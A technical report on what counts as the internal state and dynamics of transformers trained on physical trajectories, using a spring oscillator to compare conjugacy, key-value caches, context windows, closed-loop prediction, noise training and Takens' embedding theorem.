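# Defining an internal state and its dynamics for transformers trained on physical trajectories

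## What a test of sameness needs and what a transformer provides

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that carries each state to a later one. Examples include a pendulum, a planet in orbit and a turbulent fluid. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Researchers have recently trained transformers on recorded motion instead of text. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) used simple oscillators, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) used systems ranging from oscillators to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

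When such a network predicts well, it may have learned the same dynamics as the physical system, or it may only be forecasting the system's measurements. Mathematics defines "the same dynamics" exactly, by comparing the states and update rules of two systems. The physical system has both, but a transformer, as Duthé and colleagues point out, has no internal representation explicitly interpreted as the physical state. Researchers therefore have to choose a state for the transformer before they can make the comparison.

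### States, maps and sameness

A state is a quantity that, together with any new input, fixes everything the system will do next. The update map is the rule that takes the state at one time step to the state at the next:

s(t+1) = f(s(t)), or s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t+1)) if an input u arrives at each step.

Physical time runs continuously, so behind the map f stands a flow, a family of maps φ(τ), one for each length of time τ. Advancing by τ and then by σ must give the same result as advancing by both at once:

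φ(τ+σ) = φ(σ) ∘ φ(τ).

An observer who samples every Δt sees only the single map f = φ(Δt). Usually the observer does not see the whole state either, only a measurement of it:

x(t) = m(s(t)).

Now take a second system with state z and update map g. The two systems are conjugate if an invertible change of coordinates h, continuous in both directions, satisfies

h(f(s)) = g(h(s)).

In words: update first and translate afterwards, or translate first and update afterwards, and the result is the same. Bramburger, Brunton and Kutz (2021), in *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings*, spell out what follows. Periodic orbits of f and g correspond one to one, and a stable orbit corresponds to a stable orbit. Conjugacy is looser than it may sound, though. Halving a number and dividing it by three are conjugate maps, because a suitable continuous stretching of the number line turns one into the other,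 so the rate of decay does not survive the translation. If both maps are matrices and h has to be a matrix as well, the requirement tightens: the eigenvalues must agree, as Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, set out. (Matching eigenvalues are also enough, at least when none of them repeats.)

A network with thousands of internal numbers will probably not be conjugate to a pendulum with two. The more plausible relation is a factor map, a many-to-one version of h. It is a continuous map π from network states onto physical states with

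π(g(z)) = f(π(z)).

The physical system is then a coarser image of the network. Redman and colleagues call this case semi-conjugacy, and Bramburger and colleagues note that some authors use "factor map" for conjugacy itself. The direction matters because every system has a trivial factor, a single point that never moves, so a proof that the network is a factor of the physics may be trivial. The physics is a factor of the network only if the network's state encodes the full physical state and advances it correctly.

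### An oscillator seen through its position

The example for the rest of the report is a mass on a frictionless spring. Its state has two numbers, position x and velocity v. If ω is the oscillator's angular frequency, the flow simply rotates the point (x, v/ω) about the origin, and one sampling interval turns it through the angle θ = ωΔt, the phase advance per step. The observer records only x. Every such record has the form A cos(θt + c), and adding the formulas for cos(a+θ) and cos(a−θ) gives

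x(t+1) = 2cos(θ)x(t) − x(t−1).

The current position alone does not determine the next one, so it is not a state. With θ = 60° the rule becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1), and one recording runs 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1. The value 0.5 occurs twice, followed by −0.5 the first time and by 1 the second time. The current and preceding positions together determine the next one. If θ varies between recordings, the state must also include θ.

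Any system conjugate to this oscillator must also turn by θ per step, in the same or the opposite direction, so θ is a number we can check in this example.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer trained on this record receives each measurement as a token, which a linear map first turns into a vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, one per position in the sequence, and r(ℓ, t) denotes the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Each layer updates the vector by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then the output of a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the running sum at a position is called the "residual stream" because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. The network computes its prediction of x(t+1) from the last layer's vector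 at position t.

Attention works as follows. From each vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. The query at position t meets the key at every position j up to t, and each meeting yields a score. The layer exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they add up to one. It then forms the average of the values with these weights:

attention(t) = Σ a(t, j) · value(j), summed over j = 1, …, t.

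Duthé and colleagues reduced a transformer to one layer with a single attention unit (a "head"), no feed-forward network and no residual addition. They trained it to predict the motion of a lightly damped spring from two past positions. Because the attention weights are positive and share one output multiplier, both positions must enter the prediction with the same sign. Predicting a stiff spring sampled 25 times a second requires the coefficients −0.4352 and −0.9802, which are both negative, and the network reproduced its motion. A softer spring requires one positive and one negative coefficient, and the network failed to reproduce its motion. In the undamped recurrence, the boundary between these cases is θ = 90°, where 2cos(θ) changes sign. Adding a second head removed this limitation.

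### Why one activation is not a state

In a recurrent neural network, the older design for sequences, a layer computes its new hidden vector from the previous hidden vector and the current token. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) compares this update with the transformer's, in which a layer uses the representations of all tokens so far. The vector r(ℓ, t) at a single layer ℓ could serve as the state only if r(ℓ, t+1) were a function of r(ℓ, t) and the new token alone.

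A toy layer shows how this fails. Its query, key and value all equal the measurement, and it adds the attention output to the measurement. The layer is given two oscillators with different frequencies.

| Phase advance θ | First five measurements | Layer output at position 5 | Sixth measurement | Layer output at position 6 | True seventh measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.576 | 0 |
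| 72° | 1, 0.618, −0.618, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.639 | 0.618 |

At position 5 the measurement is 0, so the query is 0, all scores are equal, and attention returns the unweighted average of the five measurements. That average is 0 for both oscillators, and so is the layer's output. The sixth measurement is 1 in both cases. Its query gives more weight to larger past values, and the two oscillators have different past values, so the outputs now differ. The new activation therefore cannot be a function of only the previous activation and the new token, since both were the same for the two oscillators.

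The cause applies to transformers in general. The activation at position 5 holds one weighted average of the past, with weights computed for the query at position 5. A new token produces a new query and new weights, which the layer applies to the individual earlier positions. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a transformer's hidden state as encoding the whole prefix without depending on the preceding hidden states themselves.

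Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and training may well put everything the next step needs into one vector. But the architecture does not guarantee this, so each network has to be tested for it.

A transformer's depth also limits how far it can carry a state forward step by step, because information from position t−1 at layer ℓ reaches position t only at layer ℓ+1. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) concludes that each updated state must sit in a deeper layer than the one before, until the layers run out. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) states a matching theorem that a state passed along one position per layer needs at least t layers to reach position t. A transformer can still predict an oscillator, because many updates can sometimes be collapsed into one function of the whole input, as Mozer and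 colleagues acknowledge. With θ known, that function needs only the last two positions. A network that computes it directly can forecast well without carrying a state from step to step.

### Two meanings of "dynamics"

Much recent work describes transformers as dynamical systems, but usually with a time variable other than physical time. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory. A "vertical" trajectory follows one token's vector through the layers of a single forward pass. A "horizontal" trajectory stays at one layer and follows the newest token's vector as the sequence grows. When the tokens are measurements, only the horizontal trajectory advances in physical time.

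The vertical reading starts from the residual update, r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + change, which looks like one step of Euler's method for solving a differential equation. Fernando and Guitchounts applied this reading to Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model, in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025). They recorded the last token's vector at 64 points along the stack for 1,000 text samples and measured how far it moved between points. They also plotted each coordinate against its rate of change over depth and counted an average of 10.74 rotations, compared with roughly zero after shuffling the layer order. Their follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), computed how each layer stretches and turns small perturbations. In Llama, only about seven of the 4,096 possible directions at the input effectively survived to the top of the stack.

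Other papers use the layer axis for different purposes. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, trained a classifier on the layer-to-layer changes to separate valid from invalid reasoning, after simpler quantities such as velocity and curvature had proved unreliable. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how many statistically distinguishable vectors a model passes through from its first layer to its last. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted one linear map to all layer transitions and report that it explains about 99% of the variance in the middle layers. That figure somewhat overstates the map's accuracy, because neighbouring layers already hold similar vectors. In a comparison on five subjects, the linear map had an average relative error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for predicting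 no change.

These measurements describe how a network processes one fixed input, not a flow in physical time. Physical time stays at t as the vector passes from the first layer to the last, and a network with twice as many layers still predicts the position one Δt ahead. Halving the sampling interval would halve θ without changing the number of layers, so rotation over depth is not tied to the oscillator's rotation. Each layer also has its own weights, so a stack of layers applies a different map at every level, whereas a flow of the kind defined above composes with itself. Jaca and colleagues call the vertical map non-autonomous for this reason. The last token's vector is also not a complete state even along the layer axis, because attention brings in information from the other positions at every level.

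A network trained on trajectories may still use its layers as small integration steps between t and t+Δt. Someone would have to show this for each network by comparing its intermediate layers with the true intermediate states. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that transformers lack the inherent time-evolving dynamics of recurrent networks.

The horizontal reading uses the right time steps but has the problem described in the previous section. Jaca and colleagues write their update rule for a whole window of hidden vectors but then follow only the newest vector. They recognise that the effective state is spread over the window, so they estimate how fast nearby trajectories diverge by comparing them over stretches of 16 tokens.

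### Driven mode and closed loop

Even with the right clock, a trained network can run in two ways. In driven mode, which machine-learning papers call teacher forcing, it receives the true measurement at every step and predicts one step ahead. In closed loop, it receives its own earlier predictions instead. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024), a review of a related class of networks, describes how true data continually correct the driven system's drift, while the closed-loop system may accumulate errors.

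The oscillator shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a network has learned

x(t+1) = 2cos(θ)x(t) − 0.99x(t−1),

with 0.99 where the true rule has 1. In driven mode its error never exceeds 1% of the amplitude, no matter how long the test lasts. In closed loop each step shrinks the oscillation by a factor of √0.99, and after 1,000 steps less than 1% of it is left. The true system repeats its motion for ever and the learned one comes to rest, so the two are not conjugate.

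Something similar happens in trained networks. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trained small transformers in driven mode on the logistic map, a one-line equation that turns chaotic as a parameter r rises. The training data used only values of r below the onset of chaos. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training updates, the one-step error at unseen values of r fell from 0.00110 to 0.00024, but the closed-loop behaviour got worse. The distance between the model's long-run distribution of values and the true one rose from 0.030 to 0.087.

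In *An Arrow of Time in Stable Autonomous Generation*, Lu (2026) trained two recurrent networks with the same 500 internal units on the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos. One was trained on the original recording and the other on the recording played backwards. Both tracked their signals closely when given true data as input. When Lu closed the loop, feeding each network its own output, the forward network kept the Lorenz system's two-lobed shape, but the reversed one broke into a large oscillation. Lu also proves that no smooth, finite-dimensional autonomous system can generate the reversed motion exactly and stably through a continuous readout, so more training would not have solved the problem. A network could therefore score perfectly when driven by true data and still be unable to generate the motion stably in a closed loop.

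The definition of conjugacy compares two maps that run without input. An isolated oscillator fits this definition, but a driven network doesn't because it receives a new measurement at every step. Closing the loop removes the outside input but doesn't settle which of the network's numbers make up z. The candidates are the cache of stored attention vectors, the context window of recent measurements, a compact readout from the residual stream, a belief state that summarises the past for prediction, and the state implied by an operator estimated from the network's predictions.

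## The exact states: the cache and the context window

A transformer that runs one step at a time already stores something that meets the definition of a state. Attention uses a token's query only once, but all later queries will meet its key and value, so standard software keeps both in memory. This store is the key-value cache. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) writes the cache of one head after t tokens as

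C(t) = (K(t), V(t)),

where K(t) lists the keys k(1), …, k(t) and V(t) lists the values v(1), …, v(t).

### A state that never stops growing

The caches of all layers, together with the next token, are enough to compute the next prediction and the next cache. The update appends one key and one value per head and leaves the old entries unchanged, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a new token cannot change any vector at an earlier position. In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) derives from this property that the cache is an exact state.

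The drawback of the cache is the memory it takes. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the amount for Gemma 3-4B, a small language model from Google. The model has 34 layers with four key-value heads each, and every key and value has 256 numbers of two bytes. The cache therefore takes 136 KB per token, and over 100 MB for a conversation of 20 turns.

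The cache's growth causes a worse problem for a test of sameness. The caches after six tokens and after twelve belong to different spaces, so the update does not map one space to itself and can have no periodic orbits. The oscillator with θ = 60° returns to its starting state every six steps. A conjugacy would have to match periodic orbits with periodic orbits, so none exists between the cache and the oscillator. A factor map from caches to physical states may well exist, but in driven mode it would be little evidence of learning, because the cache contains the whole record, and position and velocity can be computed from that record even if the network is untrained.

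Qasim and colleagues also show that the cache is redundant in one sense. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual-stream vectors, so software can delete and recompute them. In six models, generating 30 tokens with and without the cache gave identical text. The result needs the residual vectors at all positions, although the paper's title might suggest that one is enough. At the bottom of the network, these vectors are just the embedded tokens, and the theorem reduces to the statement that the full history determines the prediction. The cache is an exact state because it discards none of that history.

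*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts give different vectors at the last position, and that training preserves this property. If so, the last vector and the new token determine the next vector, because one can recover the prompt, append the token and run the network again. The toy layer of the previous section does not contradict the theorem, because it had hand-picked weights and real-valued inputs, while the theorem concerns discrete tokens and allows for exceptional weights. With real-valued measurements, the property must fail for long records, because no continuous one-to-one function maps n real numbers to fewer than n. Even for tokens, an update rule that decodes the history and reruns the network need not be continuous, and it does not compress the history.

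### Linear attention as a fixed-size recurrence

A change to the attention formula removes the growth. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential score exp(q·k) with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns a vector into a list of positive features. The query then factors out of the sum over past positions, and two running sums can stand in for the cache:

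S(t) = S(t−1) + φ(k(t)) v(t)ᵀ

z(t) = z(t−1) + φ(k(t))

attention(t) = φ(q(t))ᵀ S(t) / φ(q(t))ᵀ z(t)

S is the sum of the products of keys and values, and z supplies the normalisation. Both stay the same size however long the record gets. A new query can only combine the rows of S, rather than reweight each past position separately as in ordinary attention, so the layer no longer needs the individual positions.

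Katharopoulos and colleagues note that the exponential score corresponds to a φ with infinitely many features. An ordinary transformer therefore has no finite recurrence of this form. A linear transformer is a different model and has to be trained as one.

Although the state has a fixed size, every entry of z increases at every step because all features are positive. Even a periodic input therefore never brings z back to an earlier value. Dividing both S and z by t stops the growth without changing the output, but a new token then enters with weight 1/t, so the update rule depends on time.

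### Where in the stack the current estimate sits

The cache holds everything, but a later layer can use only part of it. Mozer and colleagues argue that when a network updates a state token by token, the state moves to a deeper layer with each update. If the network tracks the oscillator this way, someone reading a fixed layer would find the estimate of position and velocity early in the recording but not later.

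Mozer and colleagues cite a finding by Lepori and colleagues that Gemma 2 9B resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bank" only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers at later tokens cannot use the resolved meaning, which leads to errors.

The limit is more serious for some update rules than for others. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that, under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, transformers of fixed depth cannot track arbitrary states over arbitrarily long sequences. But some tasks need far fewer layers than steps. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a depth proportional to log n is enough to recognise any regular language (one that a machine with finitely many states can recognise) in strings of up to n symbols.

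Another solution is to give a network's upper layers their own final state from the previous token, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*. They trained the network on strings of at most 40 bits to decide whether the number of ones was odd or even. Two versions were then 100% accurate on 256-bit strings in every run, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer did no better than chance.

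In closed loop, even an ordinary transformer can send information from its top layer to its bottom layer, because each prediction becomes the next input. If θ is known, two successive predictions determine the oscillator's full state, so the model doesn't need to carry an internal estimate from one step to the next.

### Rolling cache and recomputed window

Because memory is finite, practical systems limit the cache. Some methods score the stored tokens and keep the most important ones. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* reports a policy of this kind that nearly matched the full model, in some cases with one-eighth of the cache. The simplest policy keeps the W most recent positions, and it can be implemented in two ways that define different systems.

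A rolling cache drops the oldest keys and values and keeps the rest unchanged. A recomputed window runs the network from scratch on the last W raw tokens. With two layers and W = 2, the second layer at position t reads the first layer's vectors for t and t−1. In the rolling cache, the vector for t−1 was computed when x(t−2) was still available, so the prediction can depend on three measurements. The recomputed window excludes x(t−2), so the prediction depends on only two.

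The oscillator shows that this can matter. Three measurements reveal an unknown frequency, since

2cos(θ) = (x(t) + x(t−2)) / x(t−1)

whenever x(t−1) is not zero. So the rolling version could in principle predict springs of any stiffness, and the recomputed one could not, even with the same weights and the same W.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, measured the difference in five language models with W = 512. Each prompt contained a secret code, then filler text, then a question asking for the code, which the model had to pick from four candidates. When the code was one token outside the last 512, the recomputed window scored 24.4% on average, about chance, while the rolling cache scored 100% in all five models. This comparison overstates the rolling cache's advantage, because in this implementation the code's own entry was still in memory at the last step.

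One token further out, the rolling cache no longer held the entry. Accuracy with that cache was 32% and 47% for two Qwen models, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. In at least the last three models, later entries must have carried the information. DeLise and Cromelin note that they measured only answers, so they cannot tell which entries carried it or how much other information remained.

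This does not conflict with Qasim and colleagues' finding that recomputation changes nothing, because they recomputed from the complete history or from residual vectors that the network produced with the complete history in context.

The last W tokens are a state of the recomputed window but not of the rolling cache. With a rolling cache, two runs can share their last 512 tokens and still continue differently, because earlier tokens can still affect the output. In a network with L layers, information can come from up to L(W−1) positions back, as DeLise and Cromelin derive. For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and W = 512, that is about 16,000 tokens. Describing a rolling cache by its inputs would require a window of that length.

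### The window in closed loop

From here on the model recomputes its prediction from the last n measurements, and it runs in closed loop. One step drops the oldest entry and appends the prediction F:

G(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−n+1)) = (F(x(t), …, x(t−n+1)), x(t), …, x(t−n+2)).

G maps a space of fixed dimension to itself and needs no outside input, so the definition of conjugacy applies. Duthé and colleagues note that control engineers routinely use the same construction, turning a stack of past outputs into a state.

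Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, use the same map for language models and ask whether the state is observable, meaning that an outsider can infer it from the output. After n steps the window consists entirely of tokens that the model has emitted, so anyone who has read them knows the state. They object to calling the window a mental state, because they consider it only a copy of data, and reserve that name for the activations. The difference is only one of naming, because the activations are a function of the window, and the window therefore still determines everything the model will do.

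The paper also calls such models "nilpotent", meaning that the window comes to rest after finitely many steps without a driving input. This is true only of the shift by itself, which leaves the window full of zeros after n steps of zero input. When the model's predictions are fed back into the window, it need not come to rest, which is why a transformer can keep an oscillation going.

The visible window is not the full state if something outside it affects the predictions. Liu, Soatto and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B a hidden one-token system prompt and varied it. For GPT-2, about 35% of the internal trajectories produced the same text, even over 100 tokens. Similarly, a network trained on spring trajectories could always receive the spring's stiffness as an extra token. Its state would be the window plus the stiffness, and without the stiffness, the same window would appear to have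 several futures.

A physical flow can be run backwards, so a window map G conjugate to one must be invertible. The new window contains every entry of the old one except the oldest, which can be recovered only from the prediction. So G is invertible only if, with the other entries held fixed, the prediction is a one-to-one function of the oldest entry and can take every value that the newest entry can have. For a linear predictor, this means that the oldest entry has a nonzero coefficient.

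Good forecasting can therefore conflict with invertibility. A network given 100 measurements of a spring of known frequency needs only two of them to predict its motion. If the network has learned to ignore the other 98, its window map merges windows that differ only in those entries and cannot be conjugate to any flow.

### One oscillator, three predictors

With three delays we can work out the whole problem by hand. Write c = cos(θ). On true data the oscillator satisfies x(t) − 2c x(t−1) + x(t−2) = 0. Call the left-hand side the defect e(t). A predictor can add any multiple r of the defect to the correct rule without changing a single prediction on true data:

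x(t+1) = 2c x(t) − x(t−1) + r e(t)

Multiplied out, this is

x(t+1) = (2c+r) x(t) − (1+2cr) x(t−1) + r x(t−2).

These are all the exact linear predictors with three delays. If the window does not come from a true trajectory, the defect is not zero, and substituting the rule into the definition of e gives

e(t+1) = r e(t).

The window map therefore has three eigenvalues. Two come from the oscillator's rotation by θ, and the third is r. A noise-free recording cannot reveal r, because the defect is zero throughout it.

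The table uses θ = 60°, where 2c = 1. All three predictors correctly continue the recording 1, 0.5, −0.5 with −1. The third column shows what happens if the newest entry is off by 0.01 and the model then runs in closed loop for ten steps.

| r | Predictor | Size of the position error after 10 steps | Full window map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x(t) − x(t−1) | 0.010 | Not invertible |
| 0.5 | 1.5x(t) − 1.5x(t−1) + 0.5x(t−2) | 0.013 | Invertible, all orbits stay bounded |
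| 2 | 3x(t) − 3x(t−1) + 2x(t−2) | 13.65 | Invertible, orbits with a defect grow without limit |

With r = 0 the defect vanishes after one step, and with r = 0.5 it halves each step. In both cases the model ends up on a true oscillation with a slightly different amplitude or phase. With r = 2 the defect doubles each step, and after ten steps the error is more than ten times the amplitude of the motion.

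No two of these maps are conjugate on the full window space. A conjugacy preserves invertibility, and only the map with r = 0 is not invertible. A conjugacy also carries bounded orbits to bounded orbits, and all forward orbits are bounded for r = 0.5 but not for r = 2. However, windows from true recordings form a plane inside the three-dimensional space. On that plane the three maps coincide and are conjugate to the oscillator. Whether the network has "the same dynamics" as the oscillator therefore depends on whether the claim covers only the plane or the whole space.

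The existence of a factor map onto the oscillator does not distinguish the three systems either. Any window splits into a part in the plane and a part that is multiplied by r at every step. Discarding the second part is a continuous map that turns the window map into the oscillator's rotation. The oscillator is therefore a factor of all three systems, including the one that explodes, because the factor map discards the part that explodes. One can rule this out by also requiring that the position in the factor equal the position the network predicts.

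### What noise in the training contexts changes

Trained networks have the same problem. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict a planet's positions on an elliptical orbit. They gave a network the first 50 points and let it generate the next 50 in closed loop. With clean training data, the first errors were small, but they built up quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or escaped to infinity.

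The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. Noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 gave the most accurate orbits, and both less and more noise did worse. (The same paper examines what the networks compute internally, which a later section takes up.)

The three-delay predictors suggest why this works. Without noise, every r gives zero training error, so minimizing that error does not favor 0.5 over 2. With noise, an exact predictor has an expected squared error of σ² times the sum of its squared coefficients. This is 2σ² for r = 0, 4.75σ² for r = 0.5 and 22σ² for the explosive predictor, r = 2. The error is smallest at r = −2c/(1+2c²), which is −2/3 for θ = 60°. The absolute value of this r is at most 0.71 at any frequency, so a little noise selects a predictor whose defects die out.

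Too much noise is also harmful in the linear case, because the best predictor shrinks its coefficients to avoid amplifying the noise and is no longer exact on true data. For oscillations of amplitude 1 with random phase and θ = 60°, the closed loop loses about 0.5% of its amplitude per step at σ = 0.1 and about 11% at σ = 0.5. The planetary networks are nonlinear and have much longer windows, so these numbers do not apply to them, but the same two effects would produce an optimum at an intermediate noise level.

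Adding noise improves the score and also gives the network training data off the true trajectories, where the clean recordings had left its dynamics undetermined.

### Finitely many tokens

Many models divide the range of positions into bins and predict the next bin as a token, rather than predicting real numbers. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues describe this as a form of error correction, since a slightly wrong prediction still lands in a permitted bin. This error correction may explain why Vafa and colleagues, whose planetary experiment they revisit, got better results with bins than with continuous coordinates. With well-chosen noise, however, continuous coordinates did better than bins at every amount of training data.

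Tokens create a new obstacle to conjugacy. With V possible tokens and a window of n tokens, there are only Vⁿ full windows. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so each window has exactly one successor. Some window must therefore recur within Vⁿ steps, and from then on the output repeats. Pakniyat states the general result that every greedy trajectory is eventually periodic.

The bound gives little indication of when the repetition starts. Vafa and colleagues used 7,000 bins per coordinate, so a window of 100 tokens has more than 10³⁸⁴ possible contents. In practice the cycles can be short. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models (2026)*, language models repeatedly rewrote a sentence for 50 rounds, and under greedy decoding most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or alternated between a few. The state in that experiment was a whole sentence rather than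 a sliding window, but the same argument applies.

A greedy token model has finitely many context windows, so it must eventually repeat. An oscillator that turns by one radian per step never returns exactly to an earlier state, so the model cannot reproduce its motion indefinitely. Even at θ = 60°, where every orbit has period six, the oscillator has a continuum of amplitudes, so no invertible h can map its states to the model's windows. The oscillator cannot be a factor of the token model either, because the image of a finite set is finite. In the other direction, a continuous map from the connected plane of physical states to a finite set must be constant, so it gives only the trivial factor with one point.

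There are also only finitely many floating-point numbers, so the same argument applies to every digital simulation of an oscillator. We usually avoid this conclusion by treating rounding as an error in computing an ideal map on real numbers. A token model has no such ideal map, because the bins are part of its definition.

If the model samples the next token at random, its output is no longer forced to repeat, but the same window can have many successors, so no update map g satisfies h(f(s)) = g(h(s)). The windows instead form a Markov chain, a process in which the current window determines only the probabilities of the next one. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems (2026)* proves this for any fixed rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given a window.

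*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) also shows that a language model's chain has a single long-run distribution over windows, whatever the prompt. How quickly the chain converges to it depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three converged in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

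An undamped oscillator keeps its initial amplitude forever, but a sampled token model must eventually lose all trace of the amplitude it started with, even if its predictions are excellent over any period a test is likely to cover.

These failures come from the tokens, not the transformer. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) kept a fixed prompt and fed back a probability-weighted average of token embeddings instead of a chosen token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this gives a smooth map on an 896-dimensional space. The map settles into cycles or becomes chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the residual stream, and Jones proved that some of the cycles exist. As the temperature goes to zero, the map becomes greedy decoding with a window of one token. A transformer that outputs real-valued measurements also has a continuous window map,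 so conjugacy to a physical flow is at least possible.

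## When a window of measurements determines the physical state

In closed loop, the last n measurements determine all of the network's later outputs, but they may not determine the state of the physical system. For the spring, a window of positions determines the state only if it also determines the velocity. That depends on the physics, the sensor and the sampling interval, none of which training can change.

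Stacking successive past measurements gives a delay vector. For a state s with update map f and measurement m, it is

Ψ(s) = (m(s), m(f⁻¹(s)), m(f⁻²(s)), …).

The system is observable if a long enough finite window of measurements determines the state, meaning that two different states never share a delay vector.

### The rank test for linear systems

Turning the oscillator's state back by one step gives

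x(t−1) = cos(θ)x(t) − sin(θ)v(t)/ω,

and solving for the velocity gives

v(t)/ω = (cos(θ)x(t) − x(t−1)) / sin(θ).

If we know θ, two positions determine the state unless sin(θ) = 0. At θ = 180°, for example, the record alternates between x and −x, and the velocity never affects it.

Control theory has a general test for whether a linear system is observable. Suppose the state has N numbers, the update is s(t+1) = Fs(t) and the measurement is Hs(t), where F and H are matrices. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking H, HF, HF² and so on up to HF^(N−1) has rank N. For the oscillator, the two rows are (1, 0) and (cos θ, sin θ), which are independent unless sin θ = 0.

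*When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (Ross, Drygala and colleagues, 2025) gives the test in continuous time, with the matrix A of ds/dt = As in place of F. It also gives an equivalent condition, that no eigenvector of A has a measurement of zero. An eigenvector is a pattern of motion that only changes by a factor as time passes, so if its measurement is zero once, it stays zero. The oscillator passes the continuous-time test at every frequency, so the failure at 180° comes from the sampling. The paper calls a system observable if some sampling interval separates the states, but a data set has only one interval.

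A window can pass the test and still give an inaccurate reconstruction. At θ = 1°, an error of 0.01 in the older position becomes an error of 0.57 in v/ω, because the formula divides by sin(1°). If the two positions were a quarter of a period apart, the error would stay at 0.01.

*Stable Takens' Embedding Theorem for Non-Uniformly-Sampled Linear Systems* (Ng and Kutz, 2026) restates a theorem by Yap and Rozell that 2q delays determine the state of a system with q undamped frequencies, provided that the sampling keeps the frequencies distinct and the measurement responds to each of them. A companion theorem bounds how unevenly the delay vector stretches distances between states. For our oscillator with ℓ delays, the relative unevenness is at most 1/(ℓ|sin θ|), so a longer window helps even though two exact positions determine the state. This is a reason to give a network 100 measurements instead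 of two, although the previous section showed that the extra entries can make the window map non-invertible.

### What Takens' theorem promises

Most physical systems are nonlinear, and the standard result for them is a theorem Floris Takens published in 1981. It concerns a smooth system on a compact set of dimension d that the dynamics maps to itself, such as the attractor on which a damped and driven system settles. If the measurement is a generic smooth function that returns a single number, 2d+1 delays are enough to make Ψ an embedding, which is a smooth one-to-one map whose derivative is also one-to-one.

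The number 2d+1 comes from geometry. If a closed curve crosses itself in a plane, a small deformation moves the crossing but usually doesn't remove it. In three dimensions, a small push separates the two strands. A curve has dimension d = 1, so 2d+1 = 3.

The theorem also limits how many states can repeat. A state that returns to itself every p samples yields only p different measurements, however long the window is, so if a system has too many such states, adding more delays may not distinguish them all.

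When Ψ is an embedding, it is the change of coordinates h in the definition of conjugacy. Sliding the window along a true record then produces the same dynamics as the physical system, as the review *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) points out. This result does not involve a network, which matters for what a test on true recordings can establish.

"Generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible measurements. Takens proved that an arbitrarily small change can make a bad measurement good. In *Embedology*, Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli (1991) proved the stronger result that almost every measurement is good, and extended the theorem to fractal sets. Neither version guarantees that a particular sensor will work. Physical systems and sensors are often symmetric, and symmetry is a common reason for a measurement to be an exception. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical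 systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026) therefore requires that the measurement have no symmetries that the system lacks.

The number of delays in the theorem is sufficient but not always necessary. The oscillator's states up to some maximum amplitude form a disc, so d is 2 and the theorem calls for five delays, but two are enough. The theorem also assumes exact measurements, and Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2018) stress in *Stabilizing Embedology* that a one-to-one map may still be a poor reconstruction, placing distant states almost on top of each other. In a chaotic system, spacing the delays more widely helps only up to a point. *Position: A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling* (2026) warns that if the lag is too long, the measurements lose their correlation and the reconstructed points jump around erratically.

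The theorem also does not guarantee that a network can compress the window into d numbers. Duthé and colleagues ran into this problem with a reaction–diffusion equation, as the next section discusses.

In a simpler experiment, Duthé and colleagues used the theorem's bound to choose the window. They used the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear oscillator that settles into a steady rhythm and whose state is again a position and a velocity. When they supplied both, a plain feed-forward network given only the current values predicted the next ones about as well as a transformer, with mean squared errors around 10⁻⁷. When they supplied only the position, the plain network's error was 0.025, while a transformer given five positions reached 0.00002 in its best version. The history was useful only when the current measurement did not fully determine the state.

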